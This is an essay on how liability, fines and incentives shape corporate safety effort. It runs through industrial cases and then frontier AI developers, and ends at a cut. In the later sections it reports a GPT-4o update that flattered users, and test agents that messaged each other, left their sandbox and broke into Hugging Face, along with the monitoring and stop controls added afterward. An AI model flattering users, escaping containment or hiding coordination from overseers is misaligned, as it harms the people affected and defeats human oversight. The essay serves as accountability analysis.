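Being sued can hurt even if someone else pays. Black, Cheffins and Klausner think that lost time, aggravation and damage to reputation are the main threats to outside directors who perform badly. A defendant may have to hand over private messages and answer hostile questions under oath. In May 2026, a jury rejected Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. But Gerrit De Vynck of The Washington Post told Bennett that the public now had detailed information about Altman's personal investments (Bennett, 2026, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

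These burdens may matter especially to people who are hard to influence with money. A founder with $20 billion would hardly notice a fine, but a lawsuit would still take up their time. Altman owns no OpenAI shares, so a lawsuit against him is one of the few ways an accident could have direct consequences for him.

But a famous chief executive may be sued no matter how careful she is. The threat of a lawsuit encourages safety work only if that work makes a lawsuit less likely or easier to win. The executive in the dairy case would give up her $200,000 bonus to cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point only if being sued were at least as bad for her as losing about $19.5 million.

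In *Private Litigation and the Deterrence of Corporate Misconduct*, Cox (1997) imagines a manager who can reach a sales target, and earn a $50,000 bonus, only by illegally fixing prices with competitors. She has a 10% chance of being caught, which would cost her $1.2 million, mostly in future earnings. If she refuses, she has a 50% chance of being fired and losing $150,000. Counting the possible bonus, both choices cost her $75,000 on average. A cautious person would refuse because price-fixing could cost her so much more, but the manager may not weigh the odds this way.

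But psychological research suggests that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and often ignore unlikely events. If the manager already thinks of the bonus as hers and can keep it only by fixing prices, she may take the gamble. An executive who is already counting on her launch bonus could likewise ignore a 2% chance of an accident and the lawsuit that would follow.

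## Why have some very large penalties changed so little inside companies?

An executive who has never seen a big penalty may assume that one will not come. But several companies have paid heavily for one disaster and then caused another. And the chemical company DuPont may have had good financial reasons to keep polluting even if it expected to pay eventually.

### DuPont's decision in 1984

In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used thousands of internal documents that emerged in lawsuits to work out what DuPont knew about PFOA, a chemical it used to make the non-stick coating Teflon. From 1951 to 2013, a DuPont plant in West Virginia released PFOA into the air, the ground and the Ohio River.

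In the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that the chemical builds up in the body and does not break down. In 1981, its supplier, 3M, reported that the young of exposed rats had defects of the eyes and nostrils. DuPont then monitored seven babies whose mothers worked with PFOA, and two had similar defects. DuPont moved female employees out of the unit but told neither the authorities nor the plant's neighbours. In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area and found PFOA in it.

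In May of that year, the heads of nine business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, as the medical and legal departments wanted, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or change nothing. They changed nothing, and DuPont went on to more than double production.

Shapira and Zingales estimate that PFOA was worth about $1.1 billion in profit to DuPont, in 1984 money. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, a total of $18.8 million in 1984 money. They put the harm to health at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts. The incinerator would therefore have preserved the profit and prevented much of the harm for about a twentieth of the cost of the harm.

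### How likely did a penalty have to be?

For DuPont's shareholders, the incinerator was worth buying only if it saved more than $18.8 million in expected penalties. Between 1997 and 2017, DuPont paid or committed more than $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and related costs, including a $670 million settlement in 2017. But a payment due in 33 years is much less of a burden than one due now. About $31 million set aside in 1984, at that year's 9.8% interest rate, would have grown to $670 million by 2017. Discounted the same way, the whole bill was worth only about $100 million in 1984.

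If π is the probability that DuPont has to pay, the incinerator is worthwhile when

π × $100 million > $19 million

which means when π is above 19%. If the probability was lower, a manager who cared only about shareholders would have left the incinerator unbuilt, even if she had correctly predicted the size and date of every payment.

Shapira and Zingales think the chance of having to pay probably did seem lower, because DuPont paid only after four unlikely events. A farming family whose cattle had died found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for in their files. One of DuPont's lawyers had written frankly about PFOA in emails that the victims later obtained. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical checks before they fell ill. And the victims' lawyers spent $70 million from an earlier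 settlement on a large health study, which gave them the evidence they needed for the $670 million settlement. If each event had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all four was 6.25%.

That figure is an illustration, not an estimate, because someone might have exposed DuPont in another way, and some of the four events increased the amount it paid more than the chance of discovery. The 19% threshold also depends on the high interest rates of the time. At a 5% interest rate, the same payments would have been worth about $300 million in 1984, so a much smaller chance of having to pay would have justified the incinerator.

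We also don't know what odds the executives had in mind. The meeting memo recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard, but the memo left out important evidence. Shapira and Zingales's calculation shows that a company could foresee a billion-dollar bill and still gain by polluting. They do not claim that the executives consciously decided to harm people.

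### Why courts, regulators and reputation all failed

DuPont was partly responsible for the long delay before it paid. An in-house lawyer held workshops teaching employees to avoid creating written records about PFOA. In 1991, DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to do the study "after we are sued". Shapira and Zingales add that chemical companies often pay victims more to keep a settlement confidential, which leaves other victims unaware that they have a claim.

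Regulators depended on DuPont for information. A 1976 federal law presumed that chemicals already in use were safe unless the regulator had evidence of a substantial risk, and usually only the manufacturer had that evidence. When DuPont found PFOA near its plant at levels above its own safety guideline of one part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150. In 1991, the federal regulator briefly offered leniency to chemical companies that reported risks late. Companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. A state official who had signed an agreement with DuPont later joined the consultancy that DuPont hired to carry out the agreement.

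The executives' reputations survived as well. By 2003, when the press began to pay serious attention to PFOA, 19 of the 29 people who had been on DuPont's board in 1984 had died or retired. Journalists did not connect the other ten with the pollution or name the business executives responsible for the decision. They did mention the medical director, whose department had wanted to stop using PFOA. Chad Holliday, DuPont's chief executive for most of the 2000s, went on to chair Bank of America and Shell, and both companies praised his commitment to sustainability.

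An incinerator, by contrast, would have cost DuPont's leaders money at once. Many of them had share options, and their bonus pool depended on the company's earnings.

Shapira and Zingales conclude that fear for one's reputation works when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, and fails when it is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. The harm in the fictitious dairy case is mostly of the first kind, since people fall ill within days and someone tests the milk. But if a chatbot made millions of its users slightly more depressed over several years, the harm would look more like DuPont's. Victims might not suspect the chatbot, and its developer would hold most of the records that could link it to their illness.

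### Meta's repeated payments

In 2019, Meta agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The penalty was almost a quarter of Meta's 2018 profit but less than 1% of its market value, and its shares rose on the day newspapers reported the figure. Schwartz's *Meta agrees to $1.4 billion settlement with Texas* reports that the company settled another privacy case, over facial recognition, in 2024.

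A much larger settlement followed in August 2026, after almost every state had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding the risks. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) explains that the more widely quoted $18 billion figure reportedly includes a separate settlement with Texas. At least $12.1 billion is guaranteed, and Meta owes the rest only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety measures and make matching payments.

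Spread over ten years, the guaranteed part of the settlement costs Meta about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Its shares closed about 1% higher on the day of the announcement, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. Investors may have been relieved, because the states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions. But the settlement charge took 43% of the operating profit Meta would otherwise have made in the third quarter, which UA.News' *Meta spent $9.89 billion on child safety lawsuit settlement* puts at $22.89 billion.

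In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica. Meta plans to appeal. An analyst cited in Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) thought even this penalty would have little effect on the value of a company worth nearly $2 trillion.

The judge relied heavily on Mark Zuckerberg's messages. IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case* says the judge found that Zuckerberg knew users struggled with Facebook's privacy controls and took advantage of it. Zuckerberg still runs Meta, and other shareholders cannot remove him because he controls most of the votes. He owns only about 13% of the shares, so they bear most of the cost of a penalty. When shareholders sued him and other leaders over the $5 billion, insurers appear to have paid the settlement.

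The 2019 penalty may still have had an effect. The New Mexico judgment concerned the same scandal as the penalty, and some of the conduct in the other cases began before 2019. The 2019 order also required Facebook to set up a stronger privacy programme, and nobody can observe how the company would have behaved without one.

The 2026 settlement may change Meta's products more through its rules than through its cost. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift, and an independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. But teenagers will still see the algorithmic feed by default (Mondaq, *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement*, 2026). Kopp (2026), of the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy, argues that the penalty leaves Meta's underlying incentive in place, because the company still earns its money by selling young people's attention to advertisers.

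### PG&E and BP: safer in one place

In 2010, a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian gas and electricity company, exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. The state regulator imposed a $1.6 billion penalty in 2015. This was more than PG&E's profit for the previous year, so its size relative to profits can't explain why the penalty changed so little inside the company. A jury later convicted PG&E of pipeline safety offences and obstruction, and a judge put it on probation for five years. Prosecutors charged no individual. Peter Darbee, the chief executive at the time of the explosion, had retired in 2011 with a package worth about $35 million.

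PG&E spent heavily on its gas pipelines after San Bruno. But in November 2018, while the company was still on probation, a worn hook broke on an electricity line that was nearly a century old and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E's shares lost more than 80% of their value within about ten weeks, and the company filed for bankruptcy. It later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Again, prosecutors charged no individual. PG&E had neglected the line for decades, so it was hard to prove that any particular manager had caused the deaths.

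The oil company BP is a similar case. In 2005, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. BP set aside about $2 billion to compensate victims and paid a criminal fine of $50 million, less than one day's profit. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, partly blamed years of cost-cutting, including a 1999 target to reduce the refinery's budget by 25%. John Manzoni, who had been in charge of BP's refineries worldwide, left in 2007 to run another oil company.

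A new chief executive, Tony Hayward, promised to concentrate on safety, and BP improved its refineries. But in 2010 a blowout at a BP well destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven workers died, and the spill eventually cost BP about $65 billion, almost four times its profit for 2009. BP replaced Hayward, who later became chairman of the mining company Glencore.

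Before Texas City, BP closely tracked how often workers were hurt in falls and other everyday accidents. Managers took the improving rate as a sign that the refinery was safe, but it was a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. The same confusion persisted offshore. On the day of the blowout, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. Transocean later called 2010 its best year ever for safety and paid its executives bonuses partly on that basis. After public criticism, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

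An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it judged its safety by how often its models give rude or false answers. Those errors are common enough to measure, but executives couldn't infer much from a low rate about the chance that an agent will break into a hospital's computer systems.

BP made bigger changes after the second disaster. It set up a central safety department that could overrule local managers, and for the last quarter of 2010 it based bonuses only on safety. It has not had another accident on that scale, though two workers died in a fire at its refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in 2022. The $65 billion loss may have made BP safer when smaller penalties had not, but blowouts are rare, so BP might have avoided another one anyway.

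### Boeing and Wells Fargo: bonuses and targets

In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the American aviation regulator about the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Most of the money was compensation for airlines. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, a little more than Boeing's average weekly profit in 2018. But the crashes cost Boeing over $20 billion in total, largely because regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

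Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who still left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. Prosecutors charged only one person, a former senior pilot at the company, and a jury acquitted him. On January 5, 2024, two days before the 2021 agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and failed to put back the four bolts that held it in place.

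The 2021 agreement required Boeing to improve its controls against fraud, which would do little to stop workers from leaving out bolts. After the crashes, Boeing added operational measures, including product safety and quality, to its formula for annual bonuses. But these determined only 25% of the bonus for executives in the division that makes airliners, and financial results determined the rest. Boeing did not base most of that bonus (60%) on safety and quality until after the 2024 accident, although the crashes had already cost the company more than $20 billion and its chief executive had lost his job over them.

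At Wells Fargo, employees trying to meet sales targets opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have wanted. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years but kept the targets, so their replacements faced the same pressure. In September 2016, regulators fined the bank $185 million, about three days of its earnings. The resulting scandal had a much greater effect than the fine. Within weeks, the bank abolished the targets and its chief executive, John Stumpf, resigned.

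Stumpf eventually gave up about $69 million in pay and accepted a $17.5 million fine and a lifetime ban from banking. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, pleaded guilty to obstructing an investigation. Senior people suffered more at Wells Fargo than in the other cases, but mostly years after they had set the targets. The Federal Reserve also barred the bank from growing beyond its 2017 size until it improved its controls, and kept that limit in place until June 2025. In 2022, regulators ordered the bank to pay another $3.7 billion for mistreating customers with car loans, mortgages and accounts, though some of that conduct predated the 2016 scandal.

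### How often do punished companies offend again?

In 2021, Lisa Monaco, then the second most senior official at the US Justice Department, said that 10% to 20% of the department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before.

The 10% to 20% is the share of settlements that involve repeat offenders, not the share of punished companies that offend again. Suppose the department reaches 50 settlements in a year, and eight of them, or 16%, are with companies that have settled before. If 400 companies had settled in earlier years, only 2% of those companies settled again that year. The true proportion that offend again would be higher than 2%, because some would offend in a different year and others would never get caught.

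Big companies also have more chances to offend. If one employee in 100,000 commits a serious crime each year, a bank with 200,000 employees would average two such crimes a year, even if it made good changes after each one. Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, found that repeat offenders among public companies were much larger than other offenders, but paid smaller fines relative to their revenue and market value. The second finding fits the view that fines are too small to change the largest companies, although it doesn't prove that bigger fines would have changed them.

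### The cases nobody hears about

People write about companies like BP and PG&E because something went wrong. If a chemical company buys an incinerator because it fears lawsuits, its neighbours stay healthy and nobody investigates. Shapira and Zingales deliberately chose a respected company that, according to most theories, should have behaved well, and they make no claim about how common such cases are.

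Suppose 100 companies pay large penalties, 90 become much safer, and the other ten have another disaster. Newspapers cover the ten disasters, and a reader might conclude that penalties are useless. If only 50 had become safer, there would have been more disasters, but the five or six best known might look the same. Cases like DuPont's can show how a penalty fails, but to find out how often penalties work, researchers have to follow all the companies in an industry, including those that never cause a scandal.

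In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Shimshack and Ward compared how often American pulp and paper mills exceeded the limits in their water pollution permits before and after regulators fined a mill in the same state. In the year after a fine, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill, apparently because their managers now believed that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Warnings and other non-monetary measures had no detectable effect.

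These fines were tiny compared with those on Meta or BP. But each mill had a clear limit and had to report its discharges regularly, so a regulator could discover a violation within months, while the manager responsible was probably still there. DuPont's executives had little reason to fear being discovered that quickly. An AI developer's safety effort is also harder to check than a mill's discharges, since there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, let alone a legal limit.

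*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of many studies of corporate crime. Most measures, including punishment, had no consistent effect on their own. Combinations had the clearest effect, and regular inspections looked promising when regulators also advised companies on how to comply. The paper mills fit this pattern because their managers faced regular reporting and inspections as well as fines.

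## Who decides how much safety work an AI developer does?

Safety effort at a frontier developer results from many decisions by people in different teams. Executives choose which models to train and when to launch them, while engineers choose how to seal off the computers used to test them. Liability costs therefore have a less obvious recipient than a river pollution fine at a paper mill, where one manager runs the plant.

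### Who decides on paper

Frontier developers publish policies on how they will handle their most dangerous models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee is supposed to be able to halt a release. Not For Private Gain also notes that when OpenAI's directors make safety decisions, they must consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. Directors who follow this rule will ignore both the profit from an early launch and what a lawsuit might cost the shareholders.

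The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to two people: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, another founder. They had to inform the board before going ahead. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left the decision to several company councils and named no individual.

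| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic (May 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue training a dangerous model | Leadership, after advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Councils approve a response plan |
| Delay a launch | Leadership, with oversight by a board committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Councils |
| Length of testing | No fixed period | No fixed period | No fixed period |
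| Isolation of test environments | Staff, under rules that OpenAI tightened in 2026 | No named decision-maker | No named decision-maker |
| Staff and computing power for safety | No named decision-maker | Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the allocation of sufficient resources | No named decision-maker |

The policies are clearer about whether a model is safe enough to release than about the everyday decisions that determine how much is known about its safety by then. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, down from months. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on long-term safety. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and said it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

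The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to make suitable senior managers responsible for severe risks and to give them appropriate staff, money and computing power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company complies. But executives have a lot of freedom to decide what "appropriate" means.

Outsiders can't always tell which team is responsible for what. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

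### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged some of their worst ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains how OpenAI decided to release it.

The standard tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured flattery. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

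Holmström and Milgrom described this problem, and here winning user approval was the task the company could measure. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the model had learned to win the approval that OpenAI then counted in the update's favour. The testers noticed a problem without any threat of damages, but they could not stop the launch.

OpenAI does not identify who made the decision in its account. The company promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, and to let testers' concerns block a release even if the numbers look good. These promises make testers' concerns harder to overlook, but an executive can still overrule them.

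### What people decided before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so the test would show everything the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe several times when staff could have acted differently.

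In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test and, according to OpenAI, advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a software service inside the test environment. They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet by the next day and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the attack a day later.

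Before any of these warnings, OpenAI had also chosen not to run its monitoring software on these tests, although it already used that software to monitor the reasoning of many of its models. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face.

Stopping the test on June 27 might not have prevented the attack, since agents soon found a new way out after OpenAI rebuilt the service. But it would have given someone time to connect the alarm with what the other team had seen in May. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

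OpenAI refers to these people as "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and "leaders", and has not publicly named anyone as responsible. It published two accounts on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter post that they "should have". "Should" comes closer to admitting fault by the company, though not by any individual.

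The outside investigation was designed to explain the agents' behavior, not to settle who was responsible, so it could leave open who restarted the tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine only July 7 to 13. The warnings in May and June therefore came before the main period of the investigation. According to METR's introduction, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

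### What changed afterward

OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights", including who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. In June, the test continued because nobody had found a good enough reason to stop it. Now, when the monitoring software raises its most serious kind of alarm, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

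Monitoring a model adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*).

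OpenAI also lets software make part of the decision. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model monitoring a training run can itself trigger a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds. Any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the task is safe enough to run. This requirement helps identify who is responsible, because somebody has to approve the safety case.

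OpenAI began these changes within weeks, long before a court could have ordered it to pay damages. It may have feared lawsuits, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it had received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general by late August. But it had other reasons to act, including embarrassment and the discovery that its next model might be even better at hacking. The episode shows that a developer can increase its safety effort quickly, but it doesn't establish that liability was the cause.

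### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands*. He argued that because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He still wanted to judge each official by what that person had caused and could have known.

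Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff all played a part. Nissenbaum warned that people use the computer as a scapegoat. OpenAI's statement that its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed" is accurate, but it could distract from the people who decided how to test and monitor those agents.

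Thompson and Nissenbaum were mainly concerned with whom to hold responsible after something goes wrong. Liability works as an incentive only if people also expect, when they make their decisions, that they will be held responsible. Suppose the executive in the fictitious dairy case decides alone whether to run the extra tests. An accident would certainly cost her her job, which is worth $5 million to her. The tests cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so they save her $50,000 on average.

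Now suppose ten managers each control a tenth of the tests. Each manager's part cuts the chance of an accident by only 0.1 percentage points. If the company dismisses one of the ten at random after an accident, each has a 10% chance of being the one who goes. Running her part of the tests then saves a manager 0.1% × 10% × $5 million, or $500. With n managers, the saving for each is

Δp × C / n²

where Δp is the total fall in the probability of an accident and C is the cost of dismissal. Ten managers do not each have a tenth of the executive's incentive but a hundredth of it, because dividing the work reduces both the difference each person makes and the chance of taking the blame.

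This calculation fits a testing schedule that many people shorten by a day each. It fits the Hugging Face case less well, because the on-call staff could have recommended stopping the whole test on June 27. They seem to have lacked information, since another team had seen some of the most worrying behavior a month earlier. Harsher punishment for the on-call staff would not have given them that information.

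### How a court can blame the company alone

A court can hold a company liable, even for negligence, without identifying a careless employee. The victim can argue that the company organised its work badly, for example by giving nobody clear authority to stop a dangerous test.

Courts can also combine what different employees knew to decide what a company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The bank was fined $1.24 million. The trial judge had told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and others knew other parts, the bank knew them all. Other courts have refused to combine employees' knowledge to prove that a company intended to deceive someone.

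By the same reasoning, OpenAI knew by July 5 about the messages, the internet access and the agents' control of the software service, even if no single person knew about all three. Hugging Face would still have to prove that it suffered losses and that OpenAI's carelessness caused them, but it would not need to show that any one employee had understood the danger.

This helps victims, and it stops a company from escaping liability by keeping its teams ignorant of each other's work. But the company cannot tell from the court's finding whose bonus to cut. Kraakman's case for vicarious liability rests partly on the company's ability to find and discipline the person responsible. If the company never decided who was supposed to stop a test, it may have nobody to discipline fairly. It then pays from its general funds, possibly without reducing the budgets of the managers who ran the test.

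### Are founders easier to hold responsible?

Responsibility at the top may be clearer at frontier developers than at older companies. By the time the press took an interest in DuPont's pollution, most of the directors who had been on the board when the decision was made had died or retired. All seven of Anthropic's founders still work there, and under its 2025 policy two of them had the final say on dangerous models. Altman has led OpenAI for most of its history. If a developer launches a model over its testers' objections, only a few people could have allowed it.

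Founders also decide how much money and computing power is available for safety. The on-call staff at OpenAI did not choose how much of the company's research to monitor. If executives had earlier agreed to use an extra 20% of computing power to monitor these tests, the security team would probably have received an alert in time. A board that wanted to hold somebody responsible could therefore start with the monitoring budget instead of the decision on June 27.

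But OpenAI has not disclosed who decided to leave these tests unmonitored, or whether anyone considered the question. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so there was no launch decision to trace back to Altman. OpenAI's framework also assigns decisions to "leadership", without naming anyone in that provision. A founder may approve every launch and still know very little about an experiment that causes harm before a launch.

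Responsibility is therefore clearer for launches and budgets than for running tests day to day. Even a founder who is clearly responsible may pay little of the cost, since the company or its insurers may pay any damages and some founders have enough votes to keep their jobs.

### What moves engineers besides money

An engineer who expects to pay nothing for an accident may still work hard to prevent one because she doesn't want to hurt people or wants her colleagues to respect her work. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says he spent months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. He had no obvious financial reason to do this.

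OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, which he describes as his job (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI says all three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and it has not linked the dismissals to METR or the attack. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's emails, using access it had given her for recruiting and had not removed when she asked.

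Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right, but either way, other engineers may become more cautious about speaking up. The three researchers wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff to check this. But an engineer who had read about the case would know that three safety researchers lost their jobs in the months after the attack, and that nobody had publicly lost their job for letting the test continue.

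Since January 2026, a California whistleblower law has protected employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks at large AI developers. Their employer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Many useful warnings would not qualify, such as a tester's report that a model's behavior feels slightly off. The law also doesn't list outside auditors such as METR among the permitted recipients.

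Some people resign instead. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote publicly that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. A resignation can attract attention, but the developer loses someone who might have objected to the next risky decision. If the people most worried about safety are the most likely to leave, those who remain may be more willing to launch early.

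Colleagues can push an engineer toward more safety work or less. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended many research projects until their test environments met stricter requirements. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed with their work until then. The suspension affected researchers within weeks, whether or not they owned shares, so it gave them a strong reason to help fix the environments. It could also make an engineer who later sees a strange result hesitate to report it, because her report might stop everyone else's work.

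## How does competition between developers change the effect of liability?

While OpenAI's researchers waited for safer test environments after the Hugging Face attack, other developers could catch up. A developer loses more by waiting when its rivals are close. The threat of damages that persuades one developer to test for longer may therefore have no effect on another with closer rivals.

### When another week of tests pays

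A developer that cares only about money tests a new model for another week if

Δp × L > m + q × V

As before, Δp is the fall in the chance of an accident and L is the size of the liability loss. m is a week's lost sales, q is the chance that the developer loses its lead by waiting a week, and V is how much more the developer is worth as leader than as follower.

In this invented example, an accident would cost $10 billion. The first week of testing cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point, which reduces the expected cost by $100 million. Each further week cuts the chance by half as much as the week before, because testers find the obvious faults first. Each week of testing loses $10 million in sales, and the lead is worth $20 billion except in the last row.

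| Situation | Chance that a week's delay loses the lead | Cost of a week | Weeks of tests that pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant rival | 0.05% | $20 million | 3 |
| Closer rival | 0.4% | $90 million | 1 |
| Rival level | 1% | $210 million | 0 |
| Distant rival, lead worth $100 billion | 0.05% | $60 million | 1 |

The liability is the same in every row. Courts would have to impose more than $36 billion in liability for the accident to get the developer with the closer rival to run three weeks of tests.

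A developer may also lose its lead after an accident, which gives it another reason to test. If an accident in the example were certain to have this effect, it would cost $30 billion in all, and a week of testing would be worthwhile even if a rival were equally advanced. But customers mostly leave when they fear for themselves, so this incentive is weaker when the victims are strangers.

Trout notes that in the simplest economic models, competition does not make companies less careful toward strangers, as long as they are liable for the harm. He finds that competition can make them less careful when safety research has a large upfront cost and rivals can copy the results, or when other research brings a better return. Companies that fear bankruptcy from poor sales more than from an accident, such as a small developer that must launch soon or run out of money, also tend to take too little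 care.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggests that drug companies, which like AI developers gain from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of their failures. Drug companies also need a regulator's approval before they can sell, so a company that tests properly is not beaten to market by one that skips the tests.

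### Charging one developer or both

Suppose two developers are equally advanced and each can launch now or test for another week, with the same figures as before. If both test, neither falls behind, and each gains $90 million from the lower risk of an accident, net of lost sales. If only one tests, it makes the same $90 million gain but loses $200 million of expected value to its rival, for a net loss of $110 million. Each therefore launches now, whatever it expects the other to do, although both would be better off if both tested.

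Now suppose the law charges each developer $25 billion for an accident. The week of tests is then worth $250 million, more than the $210 million it costs to test alone, so both developers test and neither gains a lead.

If only one of two competing developers is liable for $25 billion, that developer tests its model and the other launches without testing. The tests still make the first developer's model safer, but the other developer is now more likely to take the lead. A developer beyond the reach of the courts, or too poor to pay, could therefore gain from its rivals' liability.

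If the developers act separately, they test only if an accident would cost each of them more than $21 billion. If they could make a binding agreement to wait together, anything above $1 billion would be enough. Liability can still work in this example, but competition makes the necessary amount 21 times as large.

### Models of the race

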